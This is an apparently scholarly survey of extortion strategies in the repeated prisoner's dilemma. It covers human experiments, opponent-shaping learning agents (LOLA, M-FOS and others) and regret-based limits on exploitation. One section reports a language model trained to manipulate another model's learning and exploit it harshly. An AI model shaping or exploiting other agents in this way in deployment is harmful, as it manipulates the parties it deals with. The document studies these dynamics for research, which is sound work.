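People have to find the best reply by trial and error, and may also care how much the other player gets. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 biology students in Germany each play 60 rounds against a computer program. They did not tell the students that the opponent was a program or how long the game would last. The game used the conventional payoffs, with each point worth €0.10.

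The program played one of four zero-determinant strategies: extortion with χ = 3 or χ = 1.5, or generosity with the same two factors. The extortion strategy with χ = 3 was (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0), the faster version from the previous section. In every treatment, a student who wanted to earn as much as possible should have cooperated in every round.

The extortionate programs outscored the students but earned less than the generous programs. Strong extortion averaged 1.92 points per round and mild extortion 2.08, compared with 2.37 for strong generosity and 2.35 for mild generosity. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortionate programs and 67.7% against generous ones. Against generous programs, cooperation rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Against extortionate programs, it rose only from 30.3% to 39.7%, which was not a statistically significant change,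 and a third of the students never cooperated in the last ten rounds.

Against strong extortion, a student who cooperated 10% less often scored about 0.11 points less per round and lowered the program's score by 0.29. The ratio of these losses, 2.6, is near the 3 that the strategy enforces in a long game, and it is typical of experiments in which people pay to punish others. More than half of the students said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions.

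Sixty rounds may have been too few to learn the best reply to a randomising opponent. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested this with 256 students in China. They used the strong versions of extortion and generosity and lengthened half of the games to 500 rounds. They told half of the students that their opponent was a fixed computer program, and the rest only that it was fixed. Each combination of strategy, game length and instructions had 32 students.

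| Experiment | Rounds | Told it was a program? | Which strategy earned more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbe and colleagues (2014) | 60 | No | Generosity |
| Wang and colleagues | 60 | No | Generosity |
| Wang and colleagues | 60 | Yes | No significant difference |
| Wang and colleagues | 500 | No | Generosity |
| Wang and colleagues | 500 | Yes | Extortion |

In the last of these conditions, extortion averaged 2.94 a round and generosity 2.26. The students cooperated about equally often with extortion (68.4% of rounds) and generosity (64.5%). Their cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56.3% in the first 100 rounds to 75.7% in the last 100. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report of the same condition, states that the students averaged 1.70 against extortion and 2.75 against generosity.

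Time to learn cannot be the whole explanation, because students who played 500 rounds without knowing that their opponent was a program became less cooperative toward the extortioner as the game went on. The most likely explanation is that people see defections as unfair when the opponent might be a person, and defect in return. In the German experiment, students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% after it had defected. The Chinese students who knew they faced an extortionate program for 500 rounds had largely stopped retaliating. They cooperated 78.5% of the time after it had cooperated and 60.8% after it had defected.

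They still needed time, because the immediate payoffs favor defection. Xu and colleagues calculated that after mutual cooperation with this extortioner, a student can expect 3.77 points in the next round from defecting and 2.08 from cooperating. Defecting also has the higher immediate payoff after every other outcome. The advantage of cooperating appears only when a player compares longer stretches of play, which a learner without states cannot do.

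Extortion was only modestly successful even in its best condition. It averaged 2.94, just below the payoff from steady mutual cooperation and far below the theoretical 3.73, although it reached 3.13 in the last 60 rounds. It outscored generosity partly because the generous strategy did poorly against students who kept defecting. Against a permanent defector, this generous strategy earns about 0.69, while the extortioner earns 1.

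Wang and colleagues infer that evolution would favour extortion under such conditions. That would be true only if extortioners never played one another, for instance if institutions with fixed policies dealt only with individuals.

People do try to extort other people, but they seem to succeed only when the rules of the game favour it. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that such attempts succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could replace their partners. Those who used this power to extort averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1 cents, while those who did not averaged 22.1 cents, as did their partners.

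A prize for winning has a similar effect. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes 49-round games in which extortionate players earned less than generous ones until the experimenters added a €10 bonus for winning. Their partners retaliated by defecting, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative.

### Unbending strategies

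The students' refusals could not change the program's strategy, but resistance may be worthwhile if the extortioner can learn too. In *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, Chen and Fu (2023) call a fixed memory-one strategy unbending if it meets two conditions against any extortioner. The extortioner's payoff must fall as χ rises, and neither player's payoff may depend on how quickly the extortioner hands out rewards and punishments. An extortioner that adjusts χ to earn more will then lower it toward 1.

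Generous zero-determinant strategies are unbending. Suppose the victim, Y, uses (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), the generous strategy from the previous section, which keeps Y's payoff twice as far below 3 as the extortioner's. With the conventional payoffs, solving this relation together with the one the extortioner enforces gives the extortioner a payoff of (4χ − 1)/(2χ − 1).

| χ | Extortioner's average | Unbending Y's average | Y's average if it always cooperated |
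|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.40 | 1.91 |
| 10 | 2.05 | 1.11 | 1.31 |

The last two columns show how many points Y loses by resisting. At χ = 3, Y loses about half a point a round for as long as the extortioner keeps that factor. Y recovers the loss only if the extortioner adapts, so resisting a program that never changes just lowers Y's score.

Chen and Fu also list Pavlov as unbending, but it meets their definition only if T + S is less than 2P, which is not true of the conventional payoffs. An extortioner's average payoff against Pavlov rises with χ, from 2.25 at χ = 2 to 2.36 at χ = 3 and 2.56 at χ = 10. The extortioner would earn 3 by playing tit-for-tat from the start, but lowering χ in small steps would reduce its payoff.

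Chen and Fu then considered a learner that need not start as an extortioner. In the simplified game, with benefit b and cost c, the learner cooperates with probability p₁ after the other player cooperates and p₂ after the other player defects, and it adjusts both probabilities to raise its payoff. Its opponent uses an unbending strategy of the form (1, q₂, 0, q₄), where q₂ and q₄ lie within certain limits. If b/c is at least (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.62, the learner earns the most by setting p₁ to 1, which leads to full mutual cooperation. If b/c is lower, always defecting can be its best reply.

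A learner that starts as an extortioner in this game will reach that best outcome, because its payoff rises steadily with p₁. A learner that starts near always defect may not. One example, which follows from one of Chen and Fu's formulas, has b = 3, c = 1 and the unbending strategy (1, 2/3, 0, 1/4). If p₂ is 0 and p₁ is below 1/5, lowering p₁ raises the learner's payoff, so it ends up always defecting. It then gets 1.29 a round instead of the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation, while the unbending player loses 0.43. As with the adapting paths, a learner that only looks at small changes may not reach its best reply.

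Unbending strategies may also help when many players interact. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) combines always cooperate, extortion and an unbending strategy called PSO Gambler in populations where players' positions determine whom they meet. An optimisation algorithm designed PSO Gambler to score well, and the strategy's memory-one version came fourth in Knight and colleagues' tournament. PSO Gambler's long-run share of the spatial populations stayed almost constant as the extortioners raised χ, and it limited the damage they did to cooperation.

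### Learners that also weigh fairness

An unbending player resists by holding its strategy fixed. A learner can also resist by changing its goal. Suppose it tries to maximise its own payoff minus w times the gap between the two players' payoffs. Against an extortioner, the gap is χ − 1 times the learner's surplus over P, so each extra point of surplus is worth

1 − w(χ − 1)

to the learner. Cooperating more is worthwhile only if w is below 1/(χ − 1). This limit is 1/2 at χ = 3 and 1/9 at χ = 10, so greedier extortioners provoke refusal from learners who care only a little about fairness. Against a generous strategy, the gap shrinks as the learner's payoff rises, and both goals favour cooperation.

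At χ = 3, a learner with w above 1/2 ends up at mutual defection and earns 0.91 less per round than it would by giving in. Like an unbending strategy, it recovers none of this surplus unless the extortioner responds.

This formula only partly fits the German students' behaviour. At χ = 1.5, a player would refuse only if w were above 2, meaning that they valued a one-point reduction in inequality at more than two points of their own. Yet the mildly extortionate program got less than half of the surplus that full cooperation would have given it. Slow learning and a habit of answering defection with defection probably also contributed to this shortfall.

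Caring about fairness can benefit a learner whose opponent is also learning. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) argues that, when learning rules compete, purely selfish learning is unstable because rules that also take the other player's payoff into account can displace it. A learner that keeps closing the gap between the two payoffs acts much like a strategy that enforces equal payoffs. A selfish opponent can then raise its own payoff only by raising both, and under the conditions of Chen and Zinger's theorem, an opponent that faces a fixed strategy of this kind ends up cooperating.

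## 2018 to 2026: Agents that learn to extort other learners

In most experiments on extortion, people worked out the strategy and a program carried it out. Researchers later trained agents to score well against a learning opponent without telling them how, and some of these agents learned to extort. When two such agents trained against each other, they often ended up cooperating, whereas two fixed extortioners hold each other to P, the payoff for mutual defection. The victims were mostly naive learners that adjust their whole strategy in small steps, so the results are less informative about Q-learners.

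### Shaping the opponent's next update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced the first widely used method, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, which they presented at a conference in 2018. Each player has five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each outcome of the previous round. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that set the two players' probabilities, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected discounted payoffs. A naive learner in the role of player 1 repeatedly takes the step

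θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁

where ∇₁V₁ is the direction of change in θ₁ that raises V₁ fastest, and δ is the step size. This treats θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead expects player 2 to take a naive step of its own, η∇₂V₂, and tries to raise the payoff it will get after that step. For small steps, this adds one term to the update:

δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how much player 1 gains from each possible change in player 2's strategy. The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how changes in player 1's strategy alter the direction in which player 2 learns. The added term therefore moves player 1 toward strategies that lead player 2 to learn behavior that benefits player 1.

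In the simplified game, suppose b = 2 and c = 1, future payoffs are not discounted, and player 2 cooperates with probability y whatever happens. Player 1 has reciprocity r. Raising r makes player 1 cooperate more often after player 2 cooperates, which lowers player 1's payoff by y per unit of r, so a naive learner lowers r. But each unit of r also raises player 2's payoff from cooperating by 2, and each unit of player 2's cooperation raises player 1's payoff by 2 − r. LOLA's extra term therefore pushes r up at a rate of 2η(2 − r). If r = 0 and y = 0.5, the upward push is 4η and the downward push is 0.5, so a LOLA agent becomes more reciprocal whenever η exceeds 1/8.

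Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 and a γ of 0.96. Permanent mutual cooperation scores −1 a round, and permanent mutual defection −2.

| Pair | First player's score | Second player's score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

Two naive learners learned to defect after every outcome, while two LOLA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat in most of 50 training runs. As with the conventional payoffs, Pavlov is not an equilibrium here at any γ below 1, so the experiment does not test whether shaping can lead agents to Pavlov when it is stable.

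When a LOLA agent plays a naive learner, the LOLA agent scores higher, but the naive learner also does better than it would against another naive learner. Switching from naive learning to LOLA raises a player's score whichever method the other player uses. Foerster and colleagues also ran a tournament against other learning algorithms, including Q-learners, and LOLA had the highest average return.

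They then tried to exploit LOLA with a second-order version that expects its opponent to use LOLA. The second-order agent scored −1.17 against an ordinary LOLA agent, worse than the −1.04 that an ordinary LOLA agent scores against another. But they warned that they had tested only methods that improve by small steps, and that a wider search might find a way to exploit LOLA.

To calculate LOLA's extra term, an agent must know the opponent's payoffs, current strategy and learning rule. Foerster and colleagues relaxed the need to know the strategy by having agents estimate it from the opponent's moves. They tested this in the Coin Game, in which taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2 points. LOLA agents that knew each other's strategy parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for agents that estimated them.

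### Treating the opponent's learning as the environment

A LOLA agent looks only one update ahead. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, introduced a method called M-FOS that covers many updates and does not need to know how the opponent learns. It treats the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game, in which each move is a choice of strategy:

1. Both players play an episode of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with their current strategies, and the M-FOS agent receives its payoff.
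2. The opponent updates its strategy by its own learning rule.
3. A neural network takes both players' strategies as input and chooses the M-FOS agent's strategy for the next episode.
4. After 100 episodes, training adjusts the network to raise the agent's total payoff over all of them. A new opponent then starts from a random strategy.

The opponent's learning rule stays the same throughout training, so ordinary reinforcement learning can handle this longer game. The agent still has privileged information in the prisoner's dilemma experiments, because it sees the opponent's exact probabilities of cooperating.

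With the same payoffs as before, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. An extorted player's long-run average never falls below P, which is −2 here, so no extortion strategy could have produced the naive learner's score. M-FOS produced it by changing strategies between episodes. It played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating often enough, then switched back and forth between an extortion-like strategy and defection. The naive learner takes only one small step per episode, so it was always responding to a strategy that M-FOS was about to abandon.

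To remove this advantage, Lu and colleagues replaced the naive learner with an opponent that sees M-FOS's next strategy and works out its best reply before the episode starts. M-FOS still averaged −0.71. The two players' payoffs now lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as they would under a zero-determinant extortion strategy. If the victim cooperates fully and discounting is ignored, an extortioner with extortion factor χ averages 3χ/(1 + 2χ) above P in this game. M-FOS's score is 1.29 above P, which corresponds to a χ of about 3.

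The agent was trained only to maximize its own total payoff, and nothing in the set-up referred to Press and Dyson's strategies. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026; a different Lu) includes the result in a collection of unexpected discoveries by learning algorithms and reports that it surprised the researchers.

M-FOS also exploited LOLA, but with only one of the two training methods that Lu and colleagues tried. The methods were proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, and a genetic algorithm, which generates many variants of a network and keeps the best. The table gives M-FOS's score first.

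| Opponent | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with a genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 and −2.14 | −0.745 and −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03 and −1.02 | −0.73 and −2.09 |

M-FOS and LOLA in effect cooperated when M-FOS was trained with PPO. When trained with the genetic algorithm, M-FOS pushed LOLA's payoff below that of mutual defection, which supports Foerster and colleagues' warning about wider searches. The main results report the better of the two methods for each opponent, so no single trained version of M-FOS achieved all of them.

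Two M-FOS agents trained together scored −1.01 each and mostly played tit-for-tat. At first every opponent was a naive learner, and Lu and colleagues gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents to make training more stable. They did not explain why the replacement should turn exploiters into cooperators. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) likewise describes M-FOS as commonly learning to exploit naive learners, but learning to reciprocate when two M-FOS agents are trained to shape each other.

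### How closely the learned strategies match extortion

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. Their payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1 are Foerster and colleagues' payoffs with 2 added to each. Their learning-aware agent adjusts the same five probabilities as a naive learner, but it does so to maximise its total payoff over the naive learner's whole series of updates. It learned to extort naive learners even when it began by always defecting.

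To check the resemblance, they searched for the zero-determinant extortion strategy closest to each of the strategies learned in 64 training runs. The learned strategies closely matched extortion strategies, while 64 random strategies did not. This is better evidence than a plot of near-linear payoffs because it directly compares the strategies' probabilities of cooperating.

The match is inexact for two reasons. Press and Dyson's formula applies to an endless game without discounting, whereas these agents discounted later rounds slightly (γ = 0.999). The agents also earned payoffs while the victim was still learning, whereas Press and Dyson considered only the averages after it had finished. How quickly an extortioner hands out rewards and punishments doesn't affect those final averages, but it does affect the total earned from the start of learning, because a victim that learns to cooperate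 sooner gives the extortioner higher payoffs for longer.

### Why mutual extortion can lead to cooperation

Two fixed extortioners never leave mutual defection. Suppose both use the χ = 3 strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) with the conventional payoffs, and one of them cooperates once after mutual defection. The player that cooperated then earns on average 3.25 more in total, up to the next round in which both defect, than it would have earned under continued mutual defection, and its partner earns 9.75 more. Either player therefore gains by cooperating first, though it would gain more if the other did so.

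A fixed extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection, since its fourth probability is zero. A learner can raise that probability, and it scores higher against an extortioner if it does. When both players are extortioners that can still learn, each can therefore raise its own score by becoming more cooperative. The algebra of 2012 is correct for the players' initial strategies, but it does not describe how those strategies change as the players learn.

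Meulemans and colleagues observed this change. They trained agents against naive learners until the agents became extortionate, then trained two of them against each other, and both became cooperative. This also explains why Lu and colleagues' training schedule, which followed the same order, worked.

In 32 runs, groups made up only of learning-aware agents failed to escape mutual defection. These agents update slowly, so none of them sees the others' strategies respond to its defection during the period over which it counts its payoffs. Groups that also contained naive learners reached cooperation.

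The naive learners make it unprofitable to keep defecting. Meulemans and colleagues checked which changes would help an agent that always defects in a mixed group, and found only one, which was to sometimes cooperate after a round in which it defected and the other player cooperated. This change rewards naive learners for cooperating, which the agent can then exploit. Once two learning-aware agents both reward cooperation this way, opening with cooperation also becomes profitable, and they go on to cooperate with each other.

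Agents in the mixed group do not settle on tit-for-tat either, because an agent can teach naive learners faster by departing from it slightly. The resulting strategies still cooperate fully with one another.

The same account explains why two LOLA agents cooperate even though each wrongly expects the other to be a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) points out this error and calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant". Meulemans and colleagues argue that the agents cooperate because LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts from the opponent's current strategy. If LOLA looks only a few updates ahead, the simulated learner still plays much like the real opponent, so the agent learns from a naive learner and an extortioner at once.

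Meulemans and colleagues tested this by having LOLA agents look further ahead. When they looked 20 simulated updates ahead, two LOLA agents earned little from each other. Both were trying to extort rather than simply defecting, as shown when a new naive learner trained against one of them gave in to unequal cooperation. The agents earned more when the researchers gave more weight to the opponent's actual strategy in the update.

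### Refusal, and games where shaping fails

A learner that takes its opponent's learning into account can also resist exploitation. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, tested LOLA in a small version of the ultimatum game, to which Press and Dyson compared extortion. The proposer divides $10 either equally or 8 to 2 in its own favour, and the responder can refuse the unequal split. A naive responder always learns to accept more often, since $2 is better than nothing. A LOLA responder sometimes learns to accept less often, because the proposer earns more from unequal offers than from equal ones only if the responder accepts more than five in eight of them.

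Mutual shaping can lead to bad outcomes in some games. In the version of chicken that Lu and colleagues used, mutual defection is a collision that gives each player −100, and two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 each because both kept going straight to make the other swerve. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who refuse to give in lose only the gains from cooperation, which they can recover by cooperating. In chicken, each player prefers a different equilibrium, and Hutter found that both can end up with the worst outcome when they try to shape each other.

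### Shaping without seeing the opponent's strategy

Most of these results rely on exact payoffs and on knowing the opponent's strategy. Meulemans and colleagues also trained recurrent neural networks, which receive only the history of moves and must infer the type of opponent from it. Each match consisted of 20 episodes of 10 rounds, and naive opponents updated their strategies between episodes. Three-quarters of the opponents in the mixed group were naive.

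The networks again extorted naive learners and cooperated with one another. Against a naive learner, they defected little at the start of a match and more towards the end, when they had less to gain from keeping the learner cooperative. These results required a new training rule. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same network with M-FOS's rule, the whole group defected.

The rules differ in how they weigh present and future payoffs. A naive opponent based each update on 16 episodes played in parallel, so one move in one episode had only a small effect on what it learned. M-FOS's rule gave that episode's payoff too much weight relative to the later payoffs from influencing the opponent, so the immediate gain from defecting dominated. The new rule corrects this by dividing the current episode's payoff by 16. Whether an agent learns to extort can thus depend on a detail of its training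 as well as on the game and its opponent.

They found similar behaviour in a game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. The trained agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning. The naive learners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by the older methods, because there were more apples to share.

### Learners that adapt within a single game

All these methods separate fast, naive learners from slow agents that shape them. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, asked whether one agent could play both roles. A network that remembers the whole game can adapt to its opponent during play without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Training changes the weights more slowly, over many games.

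They kept the payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and used games of 100 rounds. In half of its games, each agent played another learning agent. In the other half, it played a fixed memory-one player whose five probabilities were drawn at random. Nobody told the agent which kind of opponent it faced. Weis and colleagues trained recurrent networks with two algorithms:

- **Advantage actor-critic (A2C)** is a standard method that makes a move more likely if it led to a better result than the network expected.
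- **Predictive policy improvement (PPI)**, their own method, trains a network to predict the course of a game, including its own moves. The agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and shifts its play toward moves with higher predicted payoffs.

In 10 runs with different random seeds, agents trained with either algorithm came to cooperate with one another. Weis and colleagues then removed parts of the design to see which mattered. The agents ended in mutual defection when they trained only against other learning agents, and also when the random players remained but each agent knew from the start of the game whom it was facing.

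The second result is more informative because the mix of opponents was unchanged. An agent that is told when it faces another learner can learn to defect on that signal, without testing how the opponent responds. An agent without the signal has to watch how its opponent plays and adjust, so the opponent can influence it.

Weis and colleagues reproduced the route to cooperation one stage at a time:

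1. **Adapting within a game.** They trained a PPI agent only against random memory-one players. When it then met a particular fixed strategy, it moved quickly toward the best reply within the game.
2. **Being extorted.** They froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to make it cooperate on unequal terms. The frozen agent could still adapt within each game, but it could not learn from one game to the next that it was being exploited.
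3. **Mutual cooperation.** They took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Each drew the other toward cooperation within a game, and training then made both more cooperative from one game to the next.

In the full mixed training, the random players keep the first stage going because an agent has to adapt to do well against them. Early in that training, agents tried to extort one another at the start of a game and became more cooperative later in the game. This suggests that the separate stages also occur when agents learn everything at once.

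The evidence for the individual stages is weaker than the evidence for the final result. The PPI agent that extorted its opponent earned only about 0.9 a round, less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. An A2C agent earned about 1.25, but its irregular pattern of play looked less like extortion than a trick that worked on that opponent. Weis and colleagues identify extortion by the unequal payoffs and, unlike Meulemans and colleagues, do not compare the strategies with Press and Dyson's formula.

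The third stage was also unstable with A2C. Pairs of extortionate agents first moved toward cooperation, but in some of the five runs they later fell back into mutual defection. Those pairs trained without the random players, so they no longer faced the opponents that made adapting worthwhile. This may explain why they relapsed and agents in the mixed group did not, although Weis and colleagues attribute the relapse to unstable training.

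### From small networks to language models

Weis and colleagues suggest their result could apply to large language models, which also learn in context and train on varied data. Their networks were far smaller, with one recurrent layer of 128 units, and learned only this game.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested shaping between two copies of Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model from Google with about two billion parameters. The models chose each move by producing a single letter, without writing out any reasoning first.

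Garcia Segura and colleagues derived their method from M-FOS. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) had simplified M-FOS so that one recurrent network could both play the game and track how the opponent was changing. Their method instead put that information in the prompt. The shaping model's prompt contained the last pair of moves and a running count of how often each of the four outcomes had occurred, while the naive model's contained only the last pair of moves.

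Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive model updated its weights after every episode, and the shaping model updated only at the end of the trial, to raise its total payoff. In five runs with different seeds, two naive models playing each other ended in mutual defection and earned 1 a round. When a shaping model replaced one of them, it averaged 3.96 a round after training and its opponent averaged 0.1.

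The naive model would have earned at least 1 by always defecting, so this is harsher than extortion, which leaves the victim with a reason to cooperate. M-FOS also pushed naive learners below the payoff from mutual defection. Garcia Segura and colleagues measured these scores after training had ended, so the scores do not show how long a model that kept learning would continue to play in a way that earned it less than always defecting. In games where both players gain from coordinating, including a cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma, shaping improved the joint outcome.

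Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiment shows that one language model can learn to exploit another that learns by updating its weights. This supports only part of Weis and colleagues' argument as it applies to language models. Their route to cooperation requires two models that both adapt within a game and become open to extortion as a result, but the naive model in the experiment could respond within a game only to the previous round.

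Two features of Weis and colleagues' design may also be hard to reproduce with more capable models. First, their agents cooperated only if they did not know whom they were facing, but language models that work together may be able to identify one another from what they write. Second, their games always lasted 100 rounds, which Weis and colleagues consider long enough for small networks to behave as if the game had no end. A model that can count the rounds could learn to defect in the last one, and backward induction would then threaten cooperation in earlier rounds too.

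## 2019 to 2026: How much a known learning rule can be exploited

The agents trained by Meulemans and colleagues learned by trial and error to extort naive learners. Other researchers ask what is the most a player could gain if it knew the learner's rule in advance and planned against it. Most of their results concern learners that assign values to single actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a player can gain almost nothing from some of these learners and a great deal from others.

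### The payoff from committing first

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a repeated game between an optimiser, which plans ahead, and a learner that follows a no-regret rule. Its benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which is what the optimiser would get in a single round if it announced a mix of actions first and the learner then gave its best reply. This value is at least as high as the optimiser's payoff in any Nash equilibrium of that round. Littman and Stone's Bully used the same idea but committed to one action instead of a mix.

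Against any no-regret learner, the optimiser can get an average payoff as close to the Stackelberg value as it likes. In every round it plays the mix it would announce as Stackelberg leader, adjusted slightly so that the learner has only one best reply. Every other action then earns the learner less by at least a fixed amount, so a learner whose average regret goes to zero must play the best reply in almost every round. The proof assumes that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, meaning that no other action or mix does at least as well whatever the optimiser plays. Cooperation is dominated in the prisoner's dilemma, so that game needs a separate proof.

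The learner's rule determines whether the optimiser can exceed the Stackelberg value. The game below is Deng and colleagues' example, with 0.1 in place of a payoff that they let shrink toward zero. The optimiser chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The optimiser wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the optimiser gets −2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whatever the learner does.

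Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the learner always plays the action that would have earned it the most so far. The optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

1. In the first half, the learner plays Left and the optimiser earns 0 a round. By the end of it, the three actions would have earned the learner totals of 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right.
2. After the switch, Left's total falls by 1 a round and drops below Right's after about 50 rounds.
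3. Middle's total rises by 1 a round but takes all 500 rounds to get back to 0. Until then the learner plays Right, and the optimiser earns 2 a round for about 450 rounds.

The optimiser averages about 0.9 a round, although no commitment would have earned it more than 0. The learner finishes with a total of about 0 and has no regret, because no single action would have earned it more.

Deng and colleagues prove that this plan works against every mean-based learner, meaning one that rarely plays an action whose total has fallen well behind another's. Many standard no-regret rules are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which raises an action's probability exponentially with its total.

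The learner's mistake shows up under a stricter measure, swap regret. For each action, swap regret measures how much more the learner would have earned by playing a different action in the rounds where it chose that one. The learner played Right in roughly 450 rounds, and Middle would have earned it 1 more in each of them.

If a learner's average swap regret goes to zero, the optimiser cannot average more than the Stackelberg value. Each action the learner plays must be close to a best reply to the optimiser's average mix over the rounds in which the learner plays it. The optimiser therefore does no better in those rounds than if it had committed to that mix.

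A learner with only two actions gets this protection from any no-regret rule. It could replace every cooperation with defection, every defection with cooperation, or do both. The gain from doing both is the sum of the other two gains. A no-regret rule keeps each of those two gains from growing in proportion to the number of rounds, so their sum can't grow that fast either.

### No-regret learners in the prisoner's dilemma

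In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner's best reply to any mix is to defect, so the optimiser's best commitment is also to defect. This gives it P. The two-action result holds without the assumption about dominated actions, so P is also the most the optimiser can average in the long run.

A direct count leads to the same limit and shows how quickly cooperation must disappear. Each cooperative move costs the learner T − R against a cooperator and P − S against a defector. Let m be the smaller of the two. If the learner has cooperated in N rounds, its regret for not always defecting is at least mN. Therefore

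N ≤ regret / m

With the conventional payoffs, m is 1. If the learner's regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 200, it has cooperated in at most 200 rounds, or 2% of them. The optimiser gets at most 5 in each of those rounds and at most 1 in the others, for an average of no more than 1.08. As the learner's average regret goes to zero, its rate of cooperation and the optimiser's gain over P also go to zero.

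The count holds however the optimiser plays, so extortion strategies, trained shaping agents and tit-for-tat all fail to keep such a learner cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, the learner ends up with 1 a round, although it could earn 3 by cooperating.

Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, likewise find that a player gains nothing by planning against a learner that has a strictly dominant action, one that is best whatever the other player does. Their learner plays whichever action has the highest total payoff so far, and no sequence of moves by the other player can put another action ahead of the dominant one.

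The learner's owner may still gain by giving it false payoffs. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) describes a game in which an owner misreports a payoff to an agent with a dominant action, and the agent stops relying on that action. The other player's agent adapts, and the first owner earns more. This works only if the owner would gain by committing to something other than the equilibrium action. In the prisoner's dilemma the owner would not, because the other agent defects whatever the owner commits to.

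### Regret that counts the opponent's reactions

A no-regret learner fails to cooperate with tit-for-tat because it judges defection against the moves that tit-for-tat actually made. Arora, Dekel and Tewari proposed an alternative, policy regret, in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012). Policy regret compares the learner's total with what a single action would have earned if the learner had played it throughout and the opponent had reacted. Suppose a learner always cooperates with tit-for-tat and earns 3 a round. Ordinary regret compares this with the 5 a round that constant defection would have earned if tit-for-tat had kept cooperating. Policy regret compares it with about 1 a round, because tit-for-tat would have defected in return, so the learner has no policy regret.

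The same change exposes the learner to extortion. Against the χ = 3 strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), constant defection earns 1 a round and constant cooperation earns 1.91, the most any strategy can earn. A learner whose average policy regret goes to zero must therefore cooperate in almost every round, and the extortioner gets its full 3.73 a round.

This learner has a regret of about 1.64 a round by the ordinary measure. The extortioner cooperates in 7/11 of rounds, so defecting against the same moves would have earned 3.55 a round. No learner can satisfy both measures against this opponent, because the ordinary one requires it to defect almost always and the other requires it to cooperate almost always.

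*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) used an artificial example to prove that such conflicts can occur. After two identical moves, a player earns 1/2 for making the same move again and 1 for switching. After two different moves, it earns nothing, whichever move it makes. No plan does better in the long run than repeating one move forever, but in every round of doing so, switching appears to earn twice as much.

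A learner can keep policy regret low by playing one action for a whole block of rounds and comparing average payoffs across blocks. Arora, Dekel and Tewari showed that any no-regret rule can be adapted this way if the opponent's memory is bounded and each block is longer than that memory. The extortioner's memory has no sharp limit, since its own last move also affects its next one, but the influence of older rounds fades quickly.

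If the learner alternates between blocks of cooperation and blocks of defection, the length of the blocks can decide whether extortion succeeds. The table shows what such a learner earns per round against the same extortioner.

| Rounds in each block | While cooperating | While defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.46 | 1.51 |
| 20 | 1.68 | 1.25 |

In each defecting block, the learner first exploits the extortioner's lingering cooperation from the previous block. In each cooperating block, it has to wait for the extortioner to start cooperating again. Defection therefore still looks better with blocks of 10 rounds, but cooperation looks better with blocks of 20, so a learner that acts on the comparison then cooperates.

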